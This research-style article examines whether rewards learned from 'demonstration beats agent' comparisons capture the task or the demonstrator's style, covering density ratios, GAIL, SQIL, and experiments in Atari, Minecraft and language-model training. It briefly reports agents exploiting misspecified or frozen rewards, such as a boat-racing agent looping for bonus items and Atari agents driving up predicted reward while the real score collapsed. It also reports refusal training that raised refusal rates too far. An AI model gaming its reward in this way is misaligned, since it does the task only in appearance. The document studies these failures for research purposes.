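# Rewards learned from "demonstration beats agent" comparisons: do they capture the task or the demonstrator's style?

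## What are automatically inferred preferences, and who uses them?

An automatically inferred preference is a comparison between two pieces of behaviour, labelled by a fixed rule instead of a judge. One piece is a demonstration, a recording of a person or a stronger system doing the task. The other comes from the agent, the system being trained. The rule always marks the demonstration as better, without anyone looking at either piece. Engineers fit a reward model, a learned function that scores behaviour, to many such comparisons and then train the agent to score well. They have used this method, or similar ones, on Atari games, Minecraft, chip layouts and chatbots.

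### Rewards, demonstrations and comparisons

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions or words, to collect more reward over time. This works when someone can specify the reward, such as the score in a video game. Most tasks people want done have no score, and one they make up can reward the wrong behavior. In *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022) recall the well-known case of an agent in a boat-racing game that never finished the race because it could loop forever through the bonus items.

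One alternative is to show the agent what to do. In behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation, the agent learns to predict what the demonstrator did in each situation and then does that. But someone has to be able to perform the task, and an agent that only copies cannot do much better than the person it copies, as Ibarz, Leike and colleagues pointed out in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018).

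Another way is to ask a person to compare attempts. Someone who could never steer a many-jointed robot through a backflip can still tell which of two attempts looks more like one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) built a training loop on this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. While the agent practised against the current reward model, software picked pairs of one- to two-second clips from that practice and sent them to a person, and the reward model kept adjusting to fit all the answers so far. The person could pick a winner, call a tie, or reject the pair as impossible to compare. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach the agent a backflip.

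The step from comparisons to a reward takes one formula, the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and gets scores out of pairwise contests. Write R(A) for the sum of the rewards that the model predicts over all the steps of clip A. The probability that the judge prefers A to B is then

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

The second form shows that only the difference between the two sums matters. Chess ratings work in the same way: the gap in Elo points between two players gives the chance that one beats the other, and adding a hundred points to everybody changes nothing. To fit the reward model, a training program adjusts it until the recorded choices look as probable as possible, which means making this loss small:

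$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{\text{pairs}} \log P(\text{preferred clip} \succ \text{other clip})$$

Consider two clips, A and B, of three steps each. The model currently predicts rewards of 0.2, 0.9 and 1.1 for the steps of A, a total of 2.2, and 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 for those of B, a total of 1.2. The difference is 1.0, so the formula gives a 73 percent chance that the judge picks A. If the judge picked B, this pair adds 1.31 to the loss. If the judge picked A, it adds only 0.31, and the next adjustment is much smaller. In that case, training raises the rewards in A and lowers those in B, and once the gap has grown to 3.0, the predicted chance is 95 percent and the pair adds only 0.05. The judge compared whole clips, but the fitted model gives a reward for each step, which makes it usable for training an agent.

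### The labelling rule

Automatic inference changes only where the label comes from. It pairs a segment of a demonstration with a segment of the agent's behaviour and records the demonstration segment as preferred. The pair then goes into the same formula and loss as a human-labelled pair.

Automatically inferred preferences are attractive because they save labour. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took three to five seconds over the average question, and an experiment used between half an hour and five hours of their time. That is manageable for one simulated robot, but the work has to be repeated for every new task, and Ibarz and colleagues estimate that a human judge provides only a few hundred bits of information per hour. For language models, judging can cost more even when a machine does it. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, estimate that having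 GPT-4o score the answers for one open preference dataset cost about 10,000 US dollars.

The other attraction is that demonstrations help at the start of training, when the agent does nothing well. Two clips may both show it walking into walls, and a judge choosing between them can convey almost nothing about the goal. Novoseller, Goecks and colleagues (2023) make this their main argument in *DIP-RL*, a study of tree-chopping in Minecraft. Ordinary preference learning begins with pairs in which both sides are poor, whereas a demonstration puts one good example into every pair from the first step. The supply of pairs is also practically endless, since each recording can be compared with any number of fresh attempts by the agent.

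*Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) states the assumption behind the rule more clearly than most papers. It defines the expert as whoever earns the highest reward on average, so no other policy can have a higher average. But the rule labels individual pairs, and the expert can do worse in a given pair. For example, the rule ranks two seconds of a demonstrator walking between trees above two seconds in which an agent knocks a log loose, even though the agent made more progress. The definition also doesn't guarantee that a given demonstrator is an expert. Ibarz and colleagues recorded a human player of the racing game Enduro who was weak enough that their trained agents did better under every training condition.

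### Where the rule came from

The demonstration-beats-agent rule seems to have entered modern reward learning as an optional addition. Ibarz and colleagues were teaching agents to play Atari games from demonstrations and human-style comparisons, and in some runs they added "autolabels". They took each clip of early agent play selected for a judge, paired it with a random clip of the demonstrator as well, and marked the agent's clip as the loser. A first batch of 500 judged pairs thus produced 1,000 more. Three years later the rule became the main source of labels for Team NotYourRL, an entrant in the 2021 MineRL BASALT contest, where agents had to find a cave, build a waterfall, pen animals and build a house in Minecraft with no score to guide them. Short of time, the team ranked human clips above agent clips, agent clips above random ones, and later clips above earlier ones, guessing that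 most of the reward comes near the end. Shah and colleagues report that the resulting reward model predicted more than 80 percent of preferences but did not visibly improve the agent. *A Ranking Game for Imitation Learning* (Sikchi, 2022) treated the general idea more formally, as a game in which one player learns a reward that respects rankings between behaviours and the other learns to maximise it. DIP-RL then used the demonstration-beats-agent rule on its own, with 25 recordings of people collecting wood. Novoseller and colleagues credit the rule to NotYourRL, though the Atari autolabels came first. From 2024 the rule spread to language models, starting with the self-play method in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024), which marks a human-written answer as chosen and the model's own answer as rejected.

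Many of the language-model versions use direct preference optimization (DPO) instead of a separate reward model. DPO trains the language model directly on chosen and rejected answers, making the chosen ones more probable and the rejected ones less so. It still uses the Bradley-Terry formula, but an answer's reward is now a measure of how much more probable the model has become to give that answer since training began.

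### Who uses it now

Shaikh and colleagues use the rule for personal writing. A user supplies fewer than ten demonstrations, such as emails in their own voice, and the method ranks these above everything the model writes. It also ranks the model's later outputs above its earlier ones, because the researchers assume the model improves during training, but nine out of ten comparisons favor a demonstration.

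In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft Research used another language model, GPT-5-Chat, as the demonstrator. They wanted to teach its abilities to small open models, but had access only to its text, not its inner workings. They trained a reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss to score GPT-5-Chat's answer above the student model's, and kept updating it as the student changed. They call this reward model a discriminator, the usual word for a classifier that tells demonstrations from agent behaviour and whose output serves as a reward. The name fits because the reward model is trained to sort answers by author.

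Researchers also use automatically inferred preferences outside games and text, in chip design. In *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?*, Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026) took finished layouts that human experts had helped to make and turned each into a sequence of decisions about where to put the next block of circuitry. At every step, they labeled the expert's position as better than a random legal one. The comparison is with a random choice rather than the agent's, but the label again requires no judge. On the two designs that supplied its training data, the reward model picked the expert's move almost every time. On one of them, however, it led to worse routing and timing than a second reward, which the team had learned by a different method and which matched the expert's moves less often. The team attributes this to overfitting.

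The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a case where the rule was tried and then dropped. The developers wanted their language model to turn down unsafe requests, and tested pairs in which a human-written refusal beat whatever the model had said. The model would have been very unlikely to write these refusals itself, and training it towards them raised its refusal rate too far and damaged skills it already had. The developers switched to refusals that the model wrote under instruction, which meant both answers in each pair came from the same writer, and reported that the side effects went away.

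A similar rule has seen more use in production. Geng and colleagues prefer a larger model's answer to that of a smaller model from the same family, such as a 3-billion-parameter model over a 1.5-billion-parameter one, and use the pairs to train a third model. Neither answer comes from the agent, but the label still depends only on which model wrote each answer. The labels matched GPT-4o's preferences on 80.5 percent of pairs, a respectable rate for labels that are free. The preference tuning in *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a fully open family of language models, relies on pairs of this kind, partly mixed with pairs judged by a GPT model.

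### The task and the manner of doing it

Every label in these schemes depends on whether the demonstrator or the agent produced the behaviour. A person judging a pair looks for signs that the task is getting done, but a reward model trained only on automatic labels can use any difference between the demonstrator's behaviour and the agent's, including differences unrelated to the task.

In an invented example, a reward model for tree-chopping scores two-second clips. Chopping takes a while, so a log drops in only 10 percent of the demonstrator's clips and 2 percent of the agent's. Most pairs then contain no wood on either side. A reward that counted only wood, and guessed when the two clips tied, would match the label about 54 percent of the time. The demonstrator also moves the camera quickly and unevenly, as people do with a mouse, while the agent turns in identical small jerks. A reward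 that scored human-like camera movement and ignored wood would match the label every time. An agent trained on that reward may learn to move the camera like a human without ever cutting down a tree.

The numbers are made up, but the setting is plausible. Novoseller and colleagues restricted their agent's camera to a single increment in each direction to keep the number of possible actions manageable. Their results do not show that the learned reward depended on this restriction.

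Camera movement in the example is a source cue, a feature that helps distinguish the demonstrator from the agent, whether or not it matters to the task. Wood is a weaker source cue. So the rule treats the task intent (what the demonstrator was trying to achieve) and the demonstrator's incidental style equally, but style can easily predict the label more reliably.

The organisers of the BASALT contest judged task performance and human-likeness separately. For the main ranking, they asked people which of two agents had done the task better, and for a separate prize, which of two behaved more like a human. One team, KAIROS, came first on both, so the two qualities can go together. For some tasks they are almost the same. For example, a person who wants emails in their own voice is asking for the style.

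Elsewhere the gap matters in practice, and there is direct evidence that real data contain strong cues of the wrong kind. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) took answers to school mathematics problems from pairs of larger and smaller models. They gave a simple classifier only formatting features, such as bold type and hash marks, and tested whether it could tell chosen answers from rejected ones. It scored 83 percent for one pair of models and 100 percent for another, on a scale where 50 percent is chance and 100 percent is perfect separation.

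## What does a reward model learn when every label says the demonstration is better?

The reward model learns how much more often the demonstrator produces a given behaviour than the agent does, a quantity called the density ratio. With unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent any scoring rule, the Bradley-Terry loss leads to a reward equal to the logarithm of that ratio. A behaviour therefore scores well if it is common in the demonstrations and rare in the agent's behaviour, whether or not it helps with the task.

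### From win counts to a density ratio

Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, give a short proof. Take any two behaviours, A and B. They can meet in a training pair in two ways. Either the demonstrator did A and the agent did B, in which case the rule marks A as the winner, or the demonstrator did B and the agent did A, and B wins. Among all the pairs where A meets B, the odds of A winning are therefore

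$$\frac{p_{demo}(A)\; p_{agent}(B)}{p_{demo}(B)\; p_{agent}(A)}$$

The Bradley-Terry model predicts odds of $e^{r(A)-r(B)}$. The loss is smallest when the predicted odds equal the actual ones, so taking logarithms gives

$$r(A) - r(B) = \log\frac{p_{demo}(A)}{p_{agent}(A)} - \log\frac{p_{demo}(B)}{p_{agent}(B)}$$

This has to hold for every two behaviours at once, and one formula does it:

$$r(x) = \log\frac{p_{demo}(x)}{p_{agent}(x)} + c$$

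The constant c can be anything, because only differences in reward matter. Here x is whatever the pairs compare, such as a two-second clip or a whole answer. A game reward model that must score a clip by summing a separate reward for each step may only approximate this formula.

Ma and colleagues illustrate the formula with a demonstrator that gives answer A 80 percent of the time and answer B 20 percent, and an agent that does the reverse. Out of 100 pairs, about 64 set the demonstrator's A against the agent's B, and 4 set the demonstrator's B against the agent's A. The other 32 contain the same answer twice, so they don't affect the learned reward. A wins 16 times as often as B, so its reward is higher by log 16, or 2.77. This difference is the same whether A is right and B is wrong or the two answers differ only in punctuation.

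When a human judge labels the comparisons, the reward model learns something different from the same loss, because the odds of A beating B depend on what the judge thinks of each. How often A and B appear affects only how many times the judge compares them.

The learned reward also changes whenever the agent's data change. Ma and colleagues calculate that if half of the agent's answers come from earlier versions of it that gave A and B equally often, the gap falls from 2.77 to 2.01, although the demonstrator and both answers have not changed.

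Replacing the Bradley-Terry loss with another ranking loss doesn't change this. *Bipartite Ranking From Multiple Labels* (Lukasik, Menon and colleagues, 2025) restates a known result that any scoring rule that is optimal for ranking positive items above negative ones must order items by their probability of having the positive label. When the positive label means "came from the demonstrator", sorting by that probability gives the same order as sorting by the density ratio.

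In DPO, a setting called β controls how far the language model can move from its starting point. The formula implies that DPO with a small β exaggerates whatever sets the demonstrator apart, if training reaches the optimum. Suppose the agent in the example above is the starting model. With β at 1, the optimal model copies the demonstrator's 80-20 split. With β at 0.5, it gives A 98 percent of the time, and at 0.1, a common choice, it almost never gives B.

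### The same quantity in adversarial imitation

A discriminator reaches the density ratio by a more direct route. Let D(x) be its estimate of the probability that x is a demonstration. If it sees equal numbers from both sources, its best estimate is

$$D(x) = \frac{p_{demo}(x)}{p_{demo}(x) + p_{agent}(x)}$$

The logit of a probability D is the logarithm of its odds, log D − log(1 − D). For the best discriminator, this equals log(p_demo(x)/p_agent(x)), which is the Bradley-Terry reward without its constant.

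Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, built a method around such a discriminator, usually known as GAIL. The discriminator and the agent pull the same quantity in opposite directions:

$$\min_{agent}\;\max_{D}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{demo}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{agent}[\log(1 - D(x))]$$

Here x is a situation and the action taken in it. (Ho and Ermon write D for the probability that x came from the agent. Most later papers, like the formula here, use D for the probability that x came from the demonstrations.) Training alternates between adjusting the discriminator to separate a fresh batch of agent behaviour from the demonstrations and using reinforcement learning to make the agent look more like a demonstrator. The full objective also has a term that encourages randomness in the agent's actions, but Ho and Ermon needed it on only one of their nine tasks.

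*The relativistic discriminator* (2018) applies a version of the pairwise loss to image generation. It compares pairs of real and generated pictures, and interprets the output as the probability that the real one is more realistic. The pairwise Bradley-Terry loss and the ordinary classification loss share an optimum but don't train equally well. Chi and colleagues used each to teach a 3-billion-parameter model from GPT-5-Chat's answers. GPT-4o scored the model 45.8 before training, 47.9 after training with the classification loss, and 48.9 after training with the Bradley-Terry loss.

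### When the sources never overlap

The derivation assumes that either source could produce any behaviour. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) on generative adversarial networks makes the same assumption and notes that, without it, the discriminator's output is undefined at points that training never visits.

Suppose some cue appears in every demonstration and never in the agent's behaviour. The density ratio is then infinite for the demonstrations and zero for the agent's behaviour. A reward gap of 10 between them reduces the loss to about 0.00005 per pair, but no finite gap reduces it to zero, so training can keep pushing the rewards apart for as long as it runs, unless a penalty on large rewards or weights stops it. Novoseller and colleagues used both penalties in Minecraft and found them necessary for stable learning. They don't say why, but rewards that grow without limit are a plausible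 reason.

Another problem, besides the size of the rewards, is that the labels barely favor a reward that measures the task well over one that ignores it. Once the cue alone has brought the loss down to 0.00005, learning about the task can lower it by at most another 0.00005.

One remedy is to make the student's answers more like the demonstrations before adversarial training begins. Chi and colleagues did this by first fine-tuning their student on GPT-5-Chat's answers. When they skipped this step with a 7-billion-parameter student, its score fell from 50.8 to 49.7. They attributed the drop to the discriminator telling the student's answers from GPT-5-Chat's too easily early in training.

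### Success and a mannerism

An invented example shows how a task feature and a source cue combine. The demonstrator succeeds 90 percent of the time and the agent 10 percent. The demonstrator shows a human-looking mannerism in 99 percent of clips and the agent in 5 percent. Within each source, success and the mannerism are independent, so their log ratios add.

| Behaviour | Share of demonstrations | Share of agent behaviour | Reward |
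|---|---|---|---|
| Human-looking success | 0.891 | 0.005 | +5.18 |
| Human-looking failure | 0.099 | 0.045 | +0.79 |
| Odd-looking success | 0.009 | 0.095 | −2.36 |
| Odd-looking failure | 0.001 | 0.855 | −6.75 |

A failure with the human mannerism scores more than 3 points higher than a success without it. Success still adds 4.39 points whether or not the mannerism is present, and an agent that manages both gets the top score. But the mannerism adds 7.54 points, and if it is also easier to learn, the agent will probably pick it up first.

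What happens after that depends on whether anyone refits the reward. Say the agent now succeeds 85 percent of the time but still looks odd. In the refitted reward, success is worth only

$$\log\frac{0.90}{0.85} - \log\frac{0.10}{0.15} \approx 0.46$$

while the mannerism is still worth 7.54. At a success rate of 90 percent, success is worth nothing. At 95 percent it is worth −0.75, so the refitted reward actually penalises the agent for succeeding more often than the demonstrator. Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, make the same argument about robots: as the agent gets better at the task, the task tells the discriminator less, and irrelevant details have to do more of the work. (They also tested it on simulated robot arms.)

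The order of learning can also help. If the agent learns the mannerism first and shows it in 99 percent of clips, a refitted reward gives nothing more for it, while success still adds the full 4.39. Training can then return to the task after the delay caused by the mannerism.

### Cues the agent cannot change

That recovery is possible only if the agent can acquire the mannerism. An agent can usually change its pace, its camera movements or the length of its answers, but not the room lighting in the demonstrations or the objects' starting positions. Żołna and colleagues contrast this with image generation, where the generator controls everything the discriminator sees.

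Whether the agent controls a cue can depend on the set-up. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, trained a simulated robot hand on human demonstrations of opening a door and hammering a nail. The people could stop recording when they thought they had finished, but every agent episode lasted exactly 200 steps. Unlike a chatbot, which can shorten its answers, this agent had no way to match the length of the demonstrations.

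The effect of a cue the agent cannot control depends on how the discriminator's output is converted into a reward. If the reward is the logit itself, a constant cue lowers the reward for everything the agent does by the same amount, so the difference between success and failure stays the same. Many systems instead use −log(1 − D), which never falls below zero. In the example, the success feature gives logits of +2.2 for success and −2.2 for failure. If a lighting difference shifts the logit of every agent clip by −8, these become −5.8 and −10.2. The discriminator then classifies both clips as the agent's with near certainty, so −log(1 − D) is close to zero for each.

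| Reward | Gap between success and failure | Gap after a shift of −8 | Sign of the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| log D − log(1 − D) | 4.4 | 4.4 | Either |
| −log(1 − D) | 2.2 | 0.003 | Always positive |
| log D | 2.2 | 4.4 | Always negative |

Orsini and colleagues trained more than 500,000 agents to compare such choices. They found that −log(1 − D), despite its apparent drawbacks in this table, worked best with human demonstrations, though they had human data for only two tasks. The logit worked best with demonstrations from trained agents. They suspect the difference arises because the logit corresponds to an unlimited penalty for visiting a situation that the demonstrator never visits, which is a bad fit when the agent cannot match the demonstrator exactly.

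When episodes can end early, the sign of the reward also affects the agent's behavior. An always-positive reward encourages the agent to keep the episode going, and an always-negative one encourages it to finish. Either effect can look like good or bad imitation, even though it has nothing to do with the demonstrations.

The logit can still rank a failure above a success if the lighting changes between episodes. A failure with a shift of −3 scores −5.2, while a success with a shift of −8 scores −5.8. The calculation also assumes that the discriminator has learned the task feature correctly. But if the discriminator can already identify nearly every agent clip by the lighting, learning the task feature would reduce its training loss only slightly.

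### What if the agent matches everything?

The best defence of these methods is that the reward doesn't have to separate task from style if the agent ends up copying both. Ho and Ermon make this precise with the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy visits each situation and takes each action there, giving later steps less weight. A policy's expected total reward is the sum of each action's frequency in each situation times its reward. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore have the same expected total under every reward that depends only on the situation and the action, including the true reward, which nobody wrote down. For example, an agent that stands in front of a tree and swings as often as the demonstrator does, in the same circumstances, gets as much wood.

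With the best discriminator at every step, the GAIL agent's objective, apart from the randomness term, is to minimise the Jensen-Shannon divergence between its occupancy measure and the demonstrator's. This divergence measures how different two distributions are, from 0 when they are identical to about 0.69 when they have nothing in common. On a simulated humanoid, Ho and Ermon's agents equalled the demonstrator with every quantity of demonstrations they tried, while behavioural cloning stayed below 60 percent of its performance. The conditions were favourable because the demonstrator was itself a trained agent in the same simulator, so the two could not be told apart by human habits, lighting or camera angles.

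The guarantee covers the agent but not the reward. When the two distributions match, the density ratio is 1 everywhere and the refitted reward is the same for every behaviour, so it can't be used to train a second agent from scratch. This doesn't defeat Ho and Ermon's purpose, which was to learn a policy without having to recover a reward, and *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) classifies GAIL as an imitation algorithm for similar reasons. But it makes the method a poor choice for anyone who wants a reward that captures the task.

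Even for the agent, the guarantee holds only under several conditions, one of which is that the agent can match every cue the discriminator can detect. If it can match everything except the lighting, that is still its best option in theory, but the reward for it may be as small as the 0.003 above. If the lighting identifies the source perfectly, the divergence stays at 0.69 whatever the agent does, even if it succeeds at the task.

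The agent also needs the capacity to copy the whole distribution. Suppose the agent in the example can learn either the task or the mannerism, but not both. If it learns the task, the remaining divergence is about 0.57. If it learns the mannerism and keeps failing 90 percent of the time, the divergence is about 0.37. GAIL's objective therefore favours the agent that looks human and fails, even with a perfect discriminator and unlimited refitting. The weight the objective gives a feature depends on how well that feature identifies the source, regardless of its importance to the task.

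Limiting the discriminator's inputs might help, but it weakens the guarantee. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, 2026) restricts its discriminator to eight features of an answer, such as its length and a helpfulness score. The discriminator can do no better than chance once the averages of those features, their squares and their products are the same for the agent's answers and the demonstrations, even if the answers differ in other ways. In Ho and Ermon's experiments, simulated four-legged robots trained with two older methods, whose rewards were similarly narrow, did worse than one acting at random.

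Refitting also has to continue until the agent matches the demonstrator. Training on a frozen reward can push the agent past the demonstrator's level of whatever the reward favors, which is how language models can end up writing far longer answers than the demonstrations contain. Even with refitting, the agent often doesn't fully match the demonstrator. In one of Ma and colleagues' runs of Chi and colleagues' method, the discriminator still picked out GPT-5-Chat's answer 89 percent of the time on average over 748 updates. Wiliński and colleagues found that their discriminators could still distinguish the agents from the demonstrations after training, and they note that the signal weakens as the agent gets closer.

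Finally, there must be enough demonstrations to show the demonstrator's distribution. Ho and Ermon point out that in a large environment, a finite set of recordings leaves out most of the situations a demonstrator might visit, so an agent that matched the recordings exactly could never enter those situations. A discriminator can also learn the quirks of the particular recordings. Orsini and colleagues gave their agents 11 demonstrations per task and found that human demonstrations called for smaller discriminators, slower learning and more regularisation (penalties and other limits that discourage overfitting) than demonstrations from trained agents.

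## What happened when the rule was tried in games?

The results were mixed. In Atari games, adding automatic labels to a judge's labels helped in three of nine games and hurt in one. In Minecraft, where automatic labels replaced the judge, one team saw no visible benefit from the reward it had learned. Another team's agent learned to collect wood, but an agent with a much cruder reward collected slightly more on average. The cruder reward was 1 for everything in the demonstrations and 0 for everything the agent did.

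### Nine Atari games

Ibarz and colleagues first trained each agent to imitate recordings of an expert game tester. They cut the agent's play into clips of 25 steps, about 1.7 seconds each, and had a judge compare the clips in pairs. In most runs the judge was a program that used the real game score, which the agent never saw. On the fullest schedule, the judge labelled 500 pairs from the agent's early play and another 6,300 over the next 50 million steps. A person would need about nine hours to label that many pairs, at the team's estimate of 750 an hour. The rule's 1,000 automatic labels all came from the early play. They made up two thirds of the reward model's first training set but only 13 percent of the final one.

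The set-up removed some obvious cues to whether a clip came from the demonstrator or the agent. The reward model received four small greyscale frames at a time, with the score blacked out and no record of which buttons the player had pressed. The agent had also learned to imitate the demonstrator before the team recorded its clips, so its play probably looked more like the demonstrator's than an untrained agent's would have.

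The table gives the demonstrator's average score, the score of agents trained on the full schedule plus automatic labels, and the difference the automatic labels made compared with judged labels alone.

| Game | Demonstrator | Agent | Effect of automatic labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | Helped |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | Helped |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | Helped |
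| Beamrider | 16,204 | 4,100 | No clear difference |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 14,000 | No clear difference |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | No clear difference |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | No clear difference |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | No clear difference |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | Hurt |

The automatic labels helped in three games, the ones where an agent has most trouble finding points by exploring. In Private Eye and Montezuma's Revenge, many pairs of clips contain no points on either side, so the judge can only call a tie, whereas an automatic label always marks one clip as better. In Private Eye, judged labels made an agent that had learned by imitation play much worse unless they were combined with automatic labels.

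This is good evidence that the labels can be useful, but it doesn't show that the reward model separated the task from the demonstrator's style. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player works through a maze of rooms. A room that only the demonstrator has reached is a source cue, and reaching it is also progress. Rewarding the agent for going where the demonstrator went would therefore help it, even if the reward model had learned nothing else.

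In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks and scores far more by opening a tunnel and letting the ball bounce around behind the wall. The demonstrator never did this, and Ibarz and colleagues blame these poor demonstrations for the harm the automatic labels did. Their explanation is plausible, but they ran each condition only three times, and scores varied a lot depending on whether the agent happened to discover the tunnel. The demonstrator was also weak at Enduro and Pong, where the automatic labels did no clear harm.

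One reason may be that the team made the labels only once, when the agent still played badly. By the end of training, the Pong agent was winning by 19 points on average, while the demonstrator had lost by 8. If the team had kept adding automatic labels, those labels would have marked the better player as the worse one.

The study has no run with automatic labels alone, so it can't show what reward the rule would produce by itself. In most games the learned reward rose and fell with the real score, especially over stretches of 1,000 steps, but it had also been trained on thousands of labels based on that score. Some runs used human judges instead of automatic labels, but they were an imperfect standard too. In Montezuma's Revenge they marked down clips in which the character died, although the game doesn't penalise dying, and the agent became passive.

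### A frozen reward and a badly hidden score

To test the finished rewards, Ibarz and colleagues froze reward models from successful runs and trained new agents on them from scratch. In no game did a frozen reward work significantly better than one that the team kept updating, and in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it worked much worse. The agents found behaviour that the reward model scored highly but that earned few points, so the predicted reward kept climbing while the game score collapsed. The team thinks this happened because the learned reward matched the real score only roughly over short intervals, and an agent can exploit a reward that arrives slightly early or late.

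These are the same three games in which automatic labels helped. This overlap doesn't show that the labels were the cause, because these games are also the hardest to explore and the reward models had learned mostly from the judge.

In the ordinary runs, the judge kept this problem in check. When an agent began to exploit a loophole, the judge saw clips of it and could mark them down. Fresh automatic labels would also mark down a loophole the demonstrator never used, along with any real improvement the demonstrator never used, such as tunnelling in Breakout.

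An accident in the same project shows that even a small difference between the sources can matter. The team blacked out the score in both the demonstrations and the agent's frames, but at one point the two versions were slightly misaligned, and the agent's score fell to zero in the games that depended most on demonstrations. The failure was in the agent, not the reward model. The agent had learned what to do from the demonstration frames and apparently could not apply it to frames that looked slightly different. The team tried to make the agent less sensitive by adding noise and regularisation, but every attempt made it play significantly worse.

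Ibarz and colleagues don't report how the mismatch affected the reward model. A reward model trained on automatic labels could in principle use such a mismatch to identify the source of every clip, and so reach very high accuracy, without learning anything about the game.

### Minecraft without a judge

Team NotYourRL based its 2021 BASALT entry on the Atari system, but used automatic labels in place of the judge. Its reward model exceeded 80 percent accuracy in all four tasks but didn't visibly improve the agents, so the team's final submission used agents trained by imitation alone. These agents came third overall and first at penning animals.

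The team suspected that the winning and losing clips were easy to tell apart but conveyed little about the task. That fits what the theory predicts, but the evidence is weak. The 80 percent figure includes pairs with no demonstration, and Shah and colleagues don't give a separate figure for pairs with one. The agents were also judged informally. Novoseller and colleagues later wrote that the reward had not significantly improved performance, but the original account describes only a lack of visible improvement and doesn't mention a statistical test.

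Having people judge the comparisons might not have helped the entry. In the 2022 contest, the KAIROS team, whose members went on to write *DIP-RL*, combined imitation with a reward learned from people's comparisons of agent videos. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reports that the team won a research prize but scored −0.36, about the same as a simple behavioural-cloning agent at −0.32. Two human players scored 2.17 and 2.43. Teams could use at most ten hours of human feedback across all four tasks. Within that limit, Minecraft may have been too hard for reward learning with any kind of label.

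### A learned reward against a constant one

Novoseller and colleagues gave their agent the easier task of collecting up to four logs, and it always started at the same spot in the same world. They recorded 25 demonstrations in which the player collected all four logs, and trained the agent for 800,000 steps. They hid the log count from the agent and used it only to measure the results.

For comparison, they trained another agent with soft Q imitation learning, or SQIL (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2019), the source of the cruder reward. SQIL fills the agent's memory with demonstrations and gives each of their steps a reward of 1. As the agent practises, it adds its own steps to the memory with a reward of 0, whatever happened in them. Each training batch takes half its steps from the demonstrations and half from the agent's own practice.

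An agent can learn even when all its own actions earn no reward, because it values an action by the immediate reward plus the slightly discounted value of the situation that follows. Suppose a situation from the demonstrations is worth 5 and the discount is 0.9. An action that leads straight there earns 0 but is worth 4.5, and one that leads there in two steps is worth 4.05. An action that leads away from everything in the demonstrations is worth close to 0. The agent therefore learns to return to situations the demonstrator was in and to continue as the demonstrator did.

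Reddy and colleagues tested this in a car-racing game by starting the car at a right angle to the track, a position that appeared in none of the demonstrations. The SQIL agent turned back onto the track and averaged 375 points, compared with 480 for the expert. An agent trained by behavioural cloning tended to drive straight into the grass and averaged −45.

SQIL favours the same kind of behaviour as GAIL's learned reward, but without training a discriminator. If the same action in the same situation occurs in both halves of SQIL's training data, the copies from the demonstrations have a reward of 1 and the others have 0. The action's average reward is then the share of copies that come from the demonstrations, which is what the best possible discriminator would output if it were trained on the same data.

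On Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders, SQIL scored higher than a version of GAIL that Reddy and colleagues had corrected so that it neither favoured nor discouraged ending an episode. Compared with a version of GAIL whose reward was always positive, SQIL did worse on Breakout and about equally well on Space Invaders. An always-positive reward favours long episodes, and staying alive is the right strategy in both games, so some of that version's score probably came from the sign of the reward rather than from what the discriminator had learned about good play.

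In the tree-chopping task, DIP-RL collected all four logs in its best episode, and SQIL's best was slightly lower. Averaged over all training episodes, though, SQIL collected 13.8 percent more. The average is the better measure, because a single lucky episode can set a maximum. But the paper describes only one 800,000-step run for each method, so the difference in averages could also be luck.

The comparison is still informative because the two agents used the same learning algorithm and pre-trained image encoder, and both could replay the demonstrations during training. The main difference was that one had a learned reward and the other a constant label for each source. The constant label contains no information about wood, since the agent gets 0 for a step whether a log drops or it stares at the ground. If DIP-RL's reward model had learned something useful about chopping trees beyond what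 the source labels and the demonstrations already provided, its agent should have had an advantage, but on average it had none.

Novoseller and colleagues suggest that DIP-RL's reward kept changing during training and made learning unstable. They also argue that a learned reward has more potential, since it can give the agent credit when it performs well relative to the demonstrations. Both points may be right, because a reward model can contain good information that the agent fails to learn from when training is unstable. They proposed comparing the learned rewards with SQIL's labels but did not report doing so.

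The result also means that an agent's success is poor evidence that its reward captures the task. SQIL's agent collected wood because the demonstrator did and it could copy the demonstrator closely enough. Copying was easier because the trees were always in the same places. DIP-RL collected 149 percent more logs, and SQIL 184 percent more, than an agent that received the true log count as its reward but had no demonstrations. The difference shows how much demonstrations helped, because the learned reward can't have measured wood better than counting logs does.

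### Clumsy successes and human-looking failures

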